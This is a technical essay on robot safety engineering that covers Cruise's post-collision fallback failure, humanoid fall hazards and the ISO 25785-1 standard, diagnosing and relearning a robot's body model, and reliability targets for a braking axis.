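Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, used a graded scheme on the road. The technical investigation by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, lists five degraded states. In the mildest, the car finishes its shift and then goes for service. In the second, it returns to the depot under stricter driving limits. In the third, it pulls over, and in the fourth, it slows gradually while steering out of places such as intersections. In the fifth, it has lost its main driving system and stops quickly in its lane.

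This scheme ranks faults by how well the car can still drive. It does not cover a working car that should not move, as was the case in San Francisco in October 2023.

### Humanoids and the danger of cutting power

A humanoid needs power just to stand. Suppose its centre of mass is 0.9 m above its feet and its joints lock while it is leaning 5 degrees. Treated as a single mass on a stiff leg, it hits the floor about 1.1 s later at 4.2 m/s. An 80 kg robot releases about 700 joules in this fall, 70 times the kinetic energy of the 20 kg carriage at 1 m/s. If the joints go limp instead, the robot crumples, and where it lands is harder to predict.

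In a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in 2026, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore said that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Humanoid makers told the newspaper that they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by these robots. That is weak evidence of safety because so few humanoids work near people. Agility Robotics' machines, for example, work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory, according to the same report.

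#### What the makers say

Agility's *Built for the Real World* reports that the third generation of its Digit robot had only one functional safety feature, a remote emergency stop. The company later added a Category 1 stop. During this stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The stop therefore depends on the battery, the computer and the legs, and a fault in any of these can cause an uncontrolled fall.

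Neura Robotics, a German company, has designed its 80 kg humanoid 4NE1 to handle a joint failure. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee stops responding, for example, the robot first tries to regain its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. This would help protect people nearby, because a 1.8 m robot that topples at full length can hit someone 1.8 m away, while one that folds up lands close to where it stood. But the controller has to fold the remaining joints in the right order, using a model of a body that now has a failed knee. The report in Mint cites no test of the collapse.

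Agility announced Digit 5 in September 2026. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the robot monitors its surroundings for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. A promotional video shows it dropping to its knees when a person comes around a corner. Cutting the power does much less harm when the robot is in a low position than when it is standing.

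However, kneeling takes time. If the robot needs 2 s to kneel and a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the person covers 3.2 m before it finishes. A 1.8 m tall robot could fall on the way down, so to keep it from hitting the person, its sensors must detect them at least 5 m away, which may not be possible at a blind corner. Tangermann cites the company's claims and video, but no independent test.

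NVIDIA says that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland is examining whether IGX Thor, the computing platform Digit 5 uses to detect people, is ready for safety certification. The inspection covers the computer and its software, so it provides no evidence about how the robot kneels or falls.

Some companies avoid the problem by using wheels instead of legs. Yuzhe Qin, a co-founder of Dexmate, told the Wall Street Journal that his company's wheeled robot will not fall because the heavy battery and electronics are in the base. This lowers the centre of mass, but the tipping limit still depends on what the robot's long arms are holding and how high.

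#### Measured falls

Controlled falling can greatly reduce the forces on a robot. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways for a Unitree G1 to fall. When the motors produced no torque, the accelerations and joint forces were highest, and the force on the robot's base peaked above 400 N several times. That is only a little more than the weight of the G1, which has a mass of about 35 kg, but it is the force on the base alone and does not measure how hard the whole robot would hit a person underneath.

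*SafeFall* (2025) tested a learned protective controller in more than 5,000 falls, apparently in simulation, from many postures and at speeds of up to 4 m/s. The robot turned and stretched out an arm to absorb energy and shield its head and hands. The controller reduced peak contact force by 68.3%, peak force inside the joints by 66.8% and peak joint torque by 78.4%, compared with leaving the ordinary walking controller running through the impact. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, since a walking controller is not designed for hitting the floor. Even with the protective controller, nearly a third of the peak contact force remained.

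Some parts of the body are hard to protect by movement alone. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself with its limbs in a triangle. Its training penalised contact between the pelvis and the ground, but the pelvis still hit the ground in all three kinds of fall the researchers analysed, and they conclude that the pelvis needs more protection.

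Padding can provide some of that protection even without power. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports real falls of a PM01 humanoid after slips, power cuts and collisions with obstacles. Without padding, one or two dynamic falls were enough to crack the housing, damage circuit boards and jam or break actuators. With padding, the robot kept working after rolling down long staircases and dropping from a second-storey platform.

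These experiments mainly measure damage to the robot. Padding also lowers the peak force on a person, but it does not reduce the weight on someone pinned under an 80 kg robot. A learned falling controller's self-model may also be wrong, because the fault that caused the fall may have changed the body it learned to control. Testing falls with a failed knee or a weak shoulder would be more informative than testing only a healthy robot.

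#### The standard in preparation

Existing standards leave a gap for balancing robots that move around factories. According to the original proposal for a new standard, published by MTA, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots. The standards for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply in factories. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* names Agility as a proposer of the new standard, so at least one manufacturer with a commercial interest has been involved from the start.

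The resulting project, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO uses this term for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they move on legs or wheels. Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that ISO had approved the project in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it, and publication was planned for about May 2028. She named falling after a loss of power as one of the new hazards the standard has to address.

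By June 2026, the project had reached the committee-draft stage, in which national standards bodies comment on the text. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. The requirements can still change, and manufacturers cannot claim conformity with an international standard for this kind of robot until ISO publishes it.

The standard will also apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, which leaves out many of the places where companies want to sell humanoids. A second part is to cover how integrators set up the robots for particular jobs. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that key standards lag behind the technology and that most of the research concerns physical safety.

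### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its fallback was programmed to do, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

Exponent's investigation gives the sequence, with time measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

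| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.25 s | The software detects occupied space ahead and commands the car to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (8.3 m/s) |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to its first stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, later reaching 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s) |
| 3.8 s | Traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car's motion |
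| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts the car into a degraded state |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to its final stop |

The software detected the collision but misidentified where on the car it occurred. It located impacts using the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact. The pedestrian was so close to the car that the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and ordered a stop in the outermost lane, rather than the emergency stop it would have ordered for a frontal impact.

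The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and drove the car on to find a better one. Exponent calls the error in locating the impact the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor.

After a collision, the software treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable road user, so failing to recognise the pedestrian as a person did not affect its choice of manoeuvre. It classified the danger correctly but chose the wrong response because it had the wrong location for the impact. It had evidence against a side impact, since it had braked for something directly ahead a quarter of a second earlier. Checking whether the reason for braking matched the location of the impact might have caught the error.

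The car finally stopped because of a residual in its own motion. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated the accumulated difference as a malfunction once it became large enough. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Exponent describes the response as an immediate stop. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the response in fact slowed the car gradually, which fits the 3 s it took to come to rest. Without the wheel mismatch, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m).

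Traction control reacted 2 s before the car entered the degraded state. Wheels slip harmlessly on wet roads, so a car that stopped at every slip would be useless. But in the seconds after a collision, the car should stop if a wheel turns without moving it as expected. The right response to the same residual can therefore depend on what has just happened.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident, although it was working for Cruise and relied on the company's data. Monitoring for broken parts would therefore not have prevented the second movement. Koopman blames the design, in particular the idea that pulling over reaches a "minimal risk condition". The industry definition he cites requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk is not minimal.

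Pulling over did have a purpose. Stranded Cruise cars had blocked streets and drawn heavy criticism, and a stationary car in a traffic lane is a danger to others. Let p be the probability that somebody is under the car, H the harm from dragging that person, and B the harm from blocking the lane. Pulling over is the better choice only if

p·H < B

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, p must be below one in 10,000. An estimate that low isn't justified when the car has just hit a presumed road user and lost track of it.

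Koopman recommends that the car locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, before it moves, and that it wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. When remote operators connected to the car, within 5 s of the impact, it was already dragging the pedestrian. They had seen or heard enough to know it had hit somebody, but the car had started to move without waiting.

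## Diagnosing the change and relearning the body

A robot that has reached a safe state still has the wrong self-model. Before the robot returns to work, a person or a program has to find out what changed, correct the model and test the correction. A drift alarm helps little with the diagnosis, because quite different changes can produce the same residual.

### One slow acceleration, two causes

Suppose the motor of the braking axis responds to a force command, and friction is small enough to ignore. Then

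acceleration = gain × command / mass

where the gain is the fraction of the commanded force that the motor really delivers. A healthy motor has a gain of 1, so a command of 40 N accelerates the 20 kg carriage at 2 m/s². One morning the sensor measures only 1 m/s². The motor may have lost half its strength (0.5 × 40/20 = 1), or the carriage may be holding a 20 kg load that nobody entered in the software (1 × 40/40 = 1).

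Testing other commands cannot settle the question. The formula depends on the gain and the mass only through their ratio, which is the same under both explanations, so both predict the same acceleration for every command.

Whether the motor has weakened or the load has increased matters for safety because the brake is separate from the motor. If the motor is weak and the brake still delivers 40 N, the carriage stops from 1 m/s within 0.25 m, as before. With the extra load, it needs 0.5 m. A program that misdiagnosed the extra load as a weak motor and kept the old stopping distance would let the carriage cross the limit, even though its corrected model predicted every acceleration accurately.

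To separate the two causes, engineers need a test in which the gain and the mass have different effects:

| Test | Weak motor | Extra 20 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate with a command of 40 N | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Accelerate with a command of 20 N | 0.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| Push against a fixed force sensor with a command of 40 N | 20 N | 40 N |
| Switch the motor off and pull the carriage with 20 N | 1 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
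| Attach a known 20 kg weight and accelerate with 40 N | 0.5 m/s² | 0.67 m/s² |
| Apply a brake known to deliver 40 N | 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² |

The test with the known weight also gives the mass itself. If a₁ is the acceleration without the weight, a₂ the acceleration with it and w the weight's mass, then

mass = w·a₂ / (a₁ − a₂)

which comes to 20 kg for the weak motor and 40 kg for the loaded carriage. The brake test works only if somebody has checked the brake separately, because a half-worn brake on an empty carriage also produces 1 m/s². Letting the carriage coast may not work either. A constant friction force slows a heavy carriage less than a light one, but friction that grows in proportion to the weight slows both equally. If the gripper can put its load down, the easiest test is to do that and repeat the original movement.

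In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) encountered this ambiguity in a simulated two-legged walker controlled from camera images. A simple detector distinguished the normal walker from versions with a heavier torso almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.99), and it also recognised torso weights not used in its calibration. But eight methods for telling familiar torso weights from new ones had AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.67, at best a little better than guessing.

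When Zhao weakened the walker's actuators instead, the software classified the robot as "torso three times too heavy" in 54.3% of cases and as "normal" in the rest. Its only other category was an even heavier torso, so none of its categories was correct. A diagnostic program for a real robot needs a category for unlisted causes, and a robot placed in that category should stay out of service.

### Choosing a test that separates the rivals

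Software can choose tests by keeping a separate body model for each plausible cause. It uses each model to predict the result of every available action, then selects the action for which the predictions differ most relative to the measurement noise. On the axis, the two predicted decelerations differ by 0.17 m/s² when the weight is attached. A single deceleration reading has a spread of 0.2 m/s², but the average of 25 independent readings has a spread of 0.04 m/s², so one run would usually be enough. The force sensor is better still if it is accurate to 1 N, because the two force predictions differ by 20 N.

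Diagnosing a change requires commands on which an ensemble of models disagrees, which a planner normally avoids. The most informative action has an uncertain outcome and may be dangerous, so it is sensible to consider only actions that every rival model predicts to be safe. For instance, braking from 0.2 m/s takes 1 cm if the deceleration is 2 m/s² and 2 cm if it is 1 m/s², so either result is harmless in the middle of the rail. This does not protect against a cause that none of the models includes, so the tests also need plenty of spare room.

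Bongard, Zykov and Lipson used probing actions in *Resilient Machines through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), an experiment with a starfish-like robot on four legs. After the robot lost one leg, it found a new way of walking. According to the account that Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) give in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, the software noticed a disagreement between its self-model and its observations and then worked as follows:

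1. It kept 16 candidate models of the body, all starting from the undamaged design.
2. It simulated 36 possible actions on each candidate and picked the action on which the predicted tilt of the body differed most.
3. The robot carried out that action, and an external camera recorded the real tilt.
4. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidates at random and keeps the best, adjusted the models to fit all the results so far.
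5. After 15 actions, the software took the best model and searched for a gait that worked in it.

Fifteen actions is very few, but only half of the runs ended with a correct body model. In an earlier simulated study, the same group had needed between 600 and 1,500 tests to identify the body consistently. The selection rule did not prevent the robot from choosing an action that could tip it over.

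Koos and colleagues also built their own version of the method for a six-legged robot, and it found no working gait. Some of its models had the wrong body shape. In other runs, the search exploited the model's errors, so the gait worked in the model but failed on the floor. Koos and colleagues were comparing the method with one they had developed themselves, so the result is weaker evidence against the approach than an independent test would be.

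### Three robots that relearned their bodies from images

Later experiments replaced the list of candidate bodies with a neural network that can represent almost any shape. Chen and colleagues damaged a four-joint arm in two separate tests. In one, they unplugged a motor's data cable, so its joint stayed at 90 degrees. In the other, they attached a plastic stick to the hand. Both times, the difference between the predicted shape and the shape that five depth cameras measured rose well above its original level.

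To find the cause, the software searched for the joint angles at which the old self-model would best reproduce the observed shape. With the unplugged motor, one of these angles was near 90 degrees whatever the command, so the software identified that motor as the cause. With the stick, the angles agreed with the commands, so it diagnosed a change in the body's shape. A single observation was enough for either diagnosis. However, the method assumes that one of these two changes has occurred, and Chen and colleagues left combinations of them for later work. It would not detect a worn brake, because that leaves the robot's shape unchanged.

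The model then needed only 50 new examples to match the altered arm, compared with 7,888 in the original data set. The update took 8.13 minutes on average. At about 8 seconds each, as in the original recording, 50 examples require almost 7 minutes of random movement by an arm whose self-model is known to be wrong. Even a good model of this kind needs a safety margin, because before any damage it classified 95 planned paths in a simulation as collision-free, and three of them failed.

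Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, put the camera on the robot itself, a four-legged walker with 12 motors. They replaced its right hind leg with one that had its lower link cut in half. The robot then veered to the right when its self-model predicted a straight walk. A second network, which estimates motion from successive images of the floor, revealed the discrepancy. The robot moved at random for about 30 minutes to collect 7,000 steps of data. After retraining on these, it walked forwards again.

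The network that estimated the motion also supplied the retraining targets, and the team considered the retraining complete when the self-model's new predictions agreed with the network's estimates. If those estimates had a constant error, the self-model would learn the error and still pass the test. A robot that relearns its body this way needs to be checked with an instrument that wasn't used in the training, such as a tape measure on the floor.

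The third robot was another four-joint arm, filmed by one ordinary camera. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) fitted it with a bent link to imitate the effect of an overload, and the camera images no longer matched the model's predictions. They retrained the model with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images, and its predictions moved back towards the arm's real shape.

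Their data collection included a simple protective rule. If a joint did not come within half a degree of its target in one second, the software treated this as a collision and stopped moving in that direction. The rule is useful, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the slow carriage, because a weak motor may also need more than a second. A robot with a weak motor would then record fewer examples of the movements it needed to relearn.

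All three teams measured how accurate the new model became or how well the robot moved afterwards, but not how often it hit something, fell or exceeded a limit while learning. The experiments are good evidence that a robot can relearn its shape from a modest amount of data. They don't show whether a heavy machine could do so safely near people, which is the harder part of the problem.

### T-Resilience: keeping the old model and avoiding its errors

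A damaged robot may not need a new self-model if some of its old movements still work. Koos and colleagues built T-Resilience on this idea. Their six-legged robot kept a simulation of its undamaged body and searched for gaits that were fast in the simulation and covered about the same distance in reality.

The search worked on a population of 100 gaits for 1,000 rounds. Every 40 rounds, the robot tried one randomly chosen gait for three seconds, and the software calculated

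gap = |predicted distance − measured distance|

From these 25 trials, a regression program learned to estimate the gap for untested gaits from the pattern in which the feet touched the ground. If a leg was missing, gaits that relied on it had large gaps, so the search moved towards gaits that did not, even though the software never identified which leg was damaged. At the end, the robot tried the gaits that were fastest in simulation among those with an estimated gap below 10 cm.

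With its standard gait, the robot covered 78 cm in three seconds when undamaged, but at most 26 cm after any of five kinds of damage. T-Resilience found gaits with median distances of 30 to 65 cm. A run took about 20 minutes, and the robot was moving for about six of them. Each condition had only five runs, and after the loss of a hind leg, T-Resilience did not do clearly better than a simple trial-and-error search.

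During the search for a better gait, about half of the 25 trials with the missing hind leg tipped the robot over. The software ignored these trials, so it could not learn from a fall that similar gaits were dangerous. That many falls may be acceptable for a small laboratory robot, but not for an 80 kg humanoid.

Keeping the old self-model had the unexpected advantage of providing a check on the sensor. The robot estimated its progress from a camera, and some gaits made this estimate far too high. The trial-and-error search favored these gaits because they seemed fast. T-Resilience treated them as unreliable because the measured distance disagreed with the model's prediction.

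The method requires several ways to do the job. A six-legged robot has many gaits, and the lattice actuators of Avtges and colleagues, which keep working with several links cut, should offer similar freedom. But on the braking axis with a single brake, every stop relies on the same worn part, so the controller needs the new deceleration value.

### How much old experience to keep

A model that learns continuously will eventually correct itself, but old data can make this very slow. Suppose the model estimates the axis's deceleration as the average over all recorded stops, and the memory holds 1,000 stops at 2 m/s² when the brake suddenly drops to 1 m/s². After 100 new stops the average is still 1.91 m/s², and after 1,000 it is 1.5 m/s². If the memory held only the last 50 stops, the estimate would be correct after 50 new stops.

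A short memory has drawbacks too. An average over 50 stops is about 4.5 times as noisy as one over 1,000. If one stop in a hundred involves a very heavy load, there is a 60% chance that the last 50 include none, so the model may stop predicting accurately how the axis behaves with such a load.

Yang measured both effects on the simulated walker. When the dynamics changed, one version of the agent kept its whole memory of about 150,000 steps, while another cut it to the most recent 10,000 but kept its trained networks. A third version kept the memory and replaced the part of the network that predicts motion with an untrained one. The table gives the average scores over three runs:

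| Change | Time since the change | Keep everything | Start a new motion model | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 frames | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 frames | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Actuator strength halved | First 30,000 frames | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Actuator strength halved | Next 60,000 frames | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding old data gave the fastest recovery. In the long run it worked about as well as starting a new motion model, which performed poorly at first because it had to relearn everything. But when gravity increased by only 50%, most of the old data was still valid, and discarding it did harm. The agent that discarded its data levelled off at about 716 and did not fully recover, while the agent that kept all its data did.

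In most of these runs, the experimenter triggered the response at the known moment of the change. When the detector triggered it instead, the agent recovered equally well from doubled gravity. A real robot would also have to judge how severe the change was before deciding how much to forget. Even after relearning, the walker with half its actuator strength scored only about half as much as it had before.

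#### ARCADE

*ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) keeps several hypotheses about when the dynamics last changed, which avoids an all-or-nothing decision. Its model adds a learned correction to ordinary physical equations. A neural network, trained in advance and then frozen, turns the current state and command into features, and only the weights on these features change during operation.

At each step, the software splits every hypothesis into two. Under the first, nothing has changed, and the old evidence keeps its full weight. Under the second, a change has just occurred, and the software multiplies the weight of the old evidence by a factor below 1. It then compares how well each hypothesis explains the new measurement, keeps the most probable ones, and averages their predictions, weighted by probability.

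On the braking axis, suppose the old evidence for 2 m/s² counts as 100 readings, and 25 new readings average 1 m/s². With the old evidence at full weight, the estimate is (100 × 2 + 25 × 1)/125 = 1.8 m/s². If the factor is 0.05, the old evidence counts as only 5 readings, and the estimate is (5 × 2 + 25 × 1)/30 = 1.17 m/s². A single odd reading would not shift the estimate this much, because no change would still be the more probable hypothesis.

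In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, with pushes and reductions in mass at set times, the accumulated prediction error was 5.83 with this mechanism, 10.28 without it, and 24.03 for a model that did not adapt at all. On recordings of real drone flights with constant payloads, the advantage over the best competing method was only about 1%, plausibly because nothing changed abruptly during those flights. Yadav and colleagues then had the drone fly a figure of eight with a swinging payload and drop it between the two loops. They report more accurate tracking than with the other methods they tried.

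Dropping the payload raises the drone's ratio of thrust to mass, and so would a stronger motor. The drone needs only this ratio to follow a path, so fast adaptation can restore its performance without identifying the cause of the change. But deciding whether the drone can pick up another payload, or whether a motor needs repair, requires knowing the cause.

The mathematical guarantee is also narrower than a safety guarantee. It compares the model's total squared error with that of the best model, chosen in hindsight, that changes only a limited number of times. The excess grows with the logarithm of time and in proportion to the number of changes. This does little to limit the error in any particular stop. A related result is that the estimate converges to the truth in constant conditions, provided the movements keep exercising every feature.

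#### Adding a correction instead of rewriting the controller

Retraining can also damage behaviour that was still correct. When Zhao retrained the walker's controller for a heavier torso, its score with the normal torso fell by 20 points in one test and 50 in another. The alternative was to leave the controller unchanged and add a small correction to its commands only when the software detected a heavier torso. This caused no clear loss in normal walking.

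With the heavy torso, the correction added between 5 and 8 points to a score of about 26, a statistically clear but tiny gain. The same walker scored over 900 in tests with reduced friction, so it still could not walk properly with the heavy torso. A correction trained for weakened actuators lowered the score by 17 points, though this may be due to chance. With weak actuators, the walker sometimes failed completely and sometimes did nearly as well as one with normal actuators, and Zhao suspects that this inconsistency gave the correction no clear direction in which to learn.

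### When an ensemble trains on its own consensus

Software can also try to repair an ensemble without new measurements. If one network disagrees with the others, the software retrains it on their median prediction. This makes sense when errors are independent, for example after a faulty update has spoiled one network. If each of five networks has a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is 0.9%.

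When a brake is half worn, the networks' errors are no longer independent, because all five still predict the old deceleration of 2 m/s². If the software then updates one network with data from recent stops and its prediction falls to 1 m/s², a majority-vote rule would treat that network as faulty and train it back to 2 m/s². This would remove the only correct prediction and the disagreement that the controller might have used to detect the wear.

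Retraining a network to match the consensus is therefore safe only where recent measurements support that consensus. Before each repair, the software can compare the predictions of the majority and the dissenting network with measurements from the latest stops, and retrain whichever has the larger residuals. If it has no recent measurements of the movement they disagree about, it should slow the robot down and retrain neither until a test movement shows which is more accurate.

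### How small updates hide wear

A model that corrects itself after every movement can stay accurate while the body deteriorates. Suppose the axis stops once a minute, and its software corrects a tenth of the prediction error after each stop. If the brake loses 0.01 m/s² of deceleration per day, it loses about 0.000007 m/s² between stops. The prediction error settles where each correction equals the new loss:

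error = loss between stops / fraction corrected = 0.000007/0.1 = 0.00007 m/s²

This is nearly 3,000 times smaller than the noise in a single reading, so a monitor based on the residuals has almost nothing to detect. A rolling baseline has a similar weakness, but here the predictions themselves adjust to the wear, so the residuals look normal even against a fixed baseline.

With the updates, the planner brakes a little earlier every day, so the carriage keeps stopping in time. The danger is that the safety proof and the backup do not update. After 20 days the brake falls below the 1.8 m/s² that the proof requires. After 100 days nobody has received an alarm, although the brake is down to 1 m/s², the lowest value the backup allows for, and is still getting weaker.

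To catch this, engineers can keep a frozen copy of the model from the day the axis entered service and regularly give both versions the same standard commands. After 20 days, the current model predicts a stopping distance of 0.278 m from 1 m/s, while the frozen copy still predicts 0.25 m. An alarm on this difference would also work for a neural network, because the test compares predictions instead of parameters. The alarm limit should apply to the total change since commissioning, not to each update.

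### Returning the robot to service

RoboSAPIENS, a European research project on robots that adapt to unforeseen changes, adds a check between planning a change and carrying it out. Its control loop, MAPLE-K, has five steps that share a store of knowledge: Monitor, Analyse, Plan, Legitimate and Execute. The older MAPE-K loop for self-adapting software has no Legitimate step. For a robot with a relearned body model, this step is the natural place to decide whether the model may control the machine.

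Suppose the monitor on the braking axis has raised an alarm, and the analysis has shown that the brake is weak and the load is normal. The team plans to fit a new model and keep driving with longer stopping distances until the next maintenance. It should first collect data within limits that do not rely on either the old or the new model. If the team assumes a deceleration of only 0.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 s, a stop from 0.3 m/s takes at most 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15 m. The team can make such stops in the middle of the rail and raise the speed in stages, each time leaving enough free rail to stop under the same pessimistic assumptions. It needs the fast stops to test the brake when it is hot.

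Suppose 60 stops across the normal range of speeds and loads give a deceleration of about 1.5 m/s². The team fits the new model to 40 of them and keeps the other 20 for testing, one more than the minimum for a 95% conformal bound. The Legitimate step could then consist of these checks:

1. **Fresh data.** At 1 m/s, the real stopping distance is now about 0.33 m, and the old model is wrong by about 8 cm. The new model has to be much closer on stops that it has not seen.
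2. **Unchanged behaviour.** The motor was not at fault, so the new model should predict old recordings of acceleration as well as the old model did. If it does worse, the update has damaged something that was still correct.
3. **Safety limits.** If measurements and test errors support a minimum of 1.4 m/s², the carriage needs 0.36 m to stop from 1 m/s, plus 0.2 m for the delay. The old proof, which assumed 1.8 m/s², no longer applies, and the team has to repeat it with the new value.
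4. **The backup.** The backup allows for a deceleration of 1 m/s², so it can still stop the carriage.
5. **The cause.** A worn brake will go on wearing, so the approval needs an expiry date and a schedule of brake tests.

An accurate model can fail these checks. If the relearned deceleration were between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s², the new model might predict every stop perfectly, but the brake would no longer reliably meet the backup's assumption. The right decision would be to reject the plan and replace the brake. Software can approve small changes within a range that engineers agreed in advance, but a person should decide on anything outside it, especially when the cause is unknown.

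After approval, the new model can go through supervised operation as the first one did. If the residuals rise again, the axis should return to the cautious limits. Restoring the previous version, as is usually done in ordinary software, could be the most dangerous choice for a self-model, because that version still contains the 2 m/s² deceleration of a brake that no longer exists. The axis should return to an old model only if a mechanic has restored the body it describes. The store of knowledge therefore has to record which brake, load range and test stops each version of the model belongs to.

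## Reliability targets, safety standards and the case for deployment

Once the relearned model is back in control, the owner of the braking axis still has to decide whether the planner, drift monitor and backup are reliable enough together. Reliability engineers express this combined reliability as a rate of dangerous failures per hour. They calculate the rate from the ways the parts can fail, because accidents should be too rare to count.

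### From single faults to an accident

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list how each part of a machine can fail, what the machine then does, and what would reveal the failure.

| Part | Failure | Effect on the axis | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Loses half its force | The stopping distance doubles | Residuals during a stop, or a brake test |
| Position sensor | Slips by 0.1 m | Braking starts 0.1 m too late | Comparison with a fixed mark on the rail |
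| Computer | Runs the backup 50 ms late | The carriage travels 5 cm further | A separate timer |
| Gripper | Holds a 20 kg load that nobody entered | Braking deceleration halves | Weighing the load |
| Drift monitor | Crashes | None until another part fails | A false residual fed in as a test |

The monitor belongs in the table because it can fail unnoticed. It raises no alarms when it has crashed or when the axis is healthy, so someone has to test it regularly to check that it still works.

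This analysis covers one failure at a time, but many accidents happen only when several failures combine. A fault tree therefore starts from the accident and works back to the combinations that could cause it. At an AND gate, all the causes must be present, so engineers multiply their probabilities if the causes are independent. One cause is enough at an OR gate, where engineers add the probabilities if the causes cannot occur together.

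On the axis, the carriage crosses its limit if a hazardous drift occurs AND either the monitor misses it OR the monitor detects it but the fallback fails. Let λ be the number of hazardous drifts per hour, C the diagnostic coverage and p the probability that the fallback fails after an alarm. The monitor misses a share 1 − C of the drifts, and the fallback fails in a share C × p, so

dangerous failure rate = λ × [(1 − C) + C × p]

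Suppose a hazardous drift occurs once in 1,000 hours, the monitor detects 89% of these drifts and the fallback fails 1% of the time. The rate of dangerous failures is then 0.001 × (0.11 + 0.0089), or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is one in about 8,400 hours, slightly less than a year of continuous operation. Missed drifts cause 93% of these failures, so even a perfect fallback would reduce the rate by only about 7%.

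ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions from performance level a to e. Level d requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If the planner, monitor and fallback together served as the safety function, they would fail dangerously about 120 times as often as level d allows.

With a perfect fallback, p is zero and only λ × (1 − C) remains. To get below 10⁻⁶, the monitor may then miss at most one drift in 1,000:

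| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Coverage needed with a perfect fallback | Failure-free hours for direct proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.7% | 1 million |
| d | below 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% | 3 million |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 99.99% | 30 million |

Even with a perfect monitor, if the fallback still failed 1% of the time, the rate would be 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times the limit for level d. To meet the limit, the axis would need, for example, about 99.95% coverage and a fallback that fails at most once in 2,000 attempts. Engineers could instead keep the original monitor and fallback and make the drifts rarer, but a hazardous drift could then occur no more than once in about 14 years of continuous operation.

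### Why a detection rate is not diagnostic coverage

The 89% in this example is the share of faulty hardware trials in which RAPT, the humanoid monitor described earlier, raised an alarm. The researchers chose those trials, and the rate is not certified coverage. Even at 95%, the upper end of the rate's plausible range, the axis would have about 6 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.

Diagnostic coverage weights each fault by how often it occurs in service:

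coverage = rate of dangerous faults detected in time / rate of all dangerous faults

Suppose a monitor detects 99% of sensor faults but 60% of worn brakes. In a test with equal numbers of each, it detects about 80% of the faults. If worn brakes make up nine-tenths of the dangerous faults in service and sensor faults the rest, it detects only about 64% of the dangerous faults. A detection also counts only if the alarm leaves enough time to respond, and the RAPT trials did not measure whether alarms did so.

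The denominator of the coverage fraction includes faults that nobody has thought of. Engineers can estimate the rates of known faults from service records and component data, but they also need an argument that their list of faults is complete. To support 99.9% coverage by testing alone, a monitor would have to detect about 3,000 faults in a row, sampled in proportion to how often they occur in service.

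### Common-cause failure

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is correct only for independent failures. Suppose two brakes each fail in 1% of emergency stops. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 stops. Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes by assuming that a fraction β of each brake's failures also disables the other. With β = 5%, the probability that both fail is about

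0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0006

This is six times higher than the estimate that assumes independent failures, and most of it comes from the shared causes. Oil on the rail could disable both brakes, or a technician could adjust both incorrectly. A third brake of the same kind would do little to reduce either risk.

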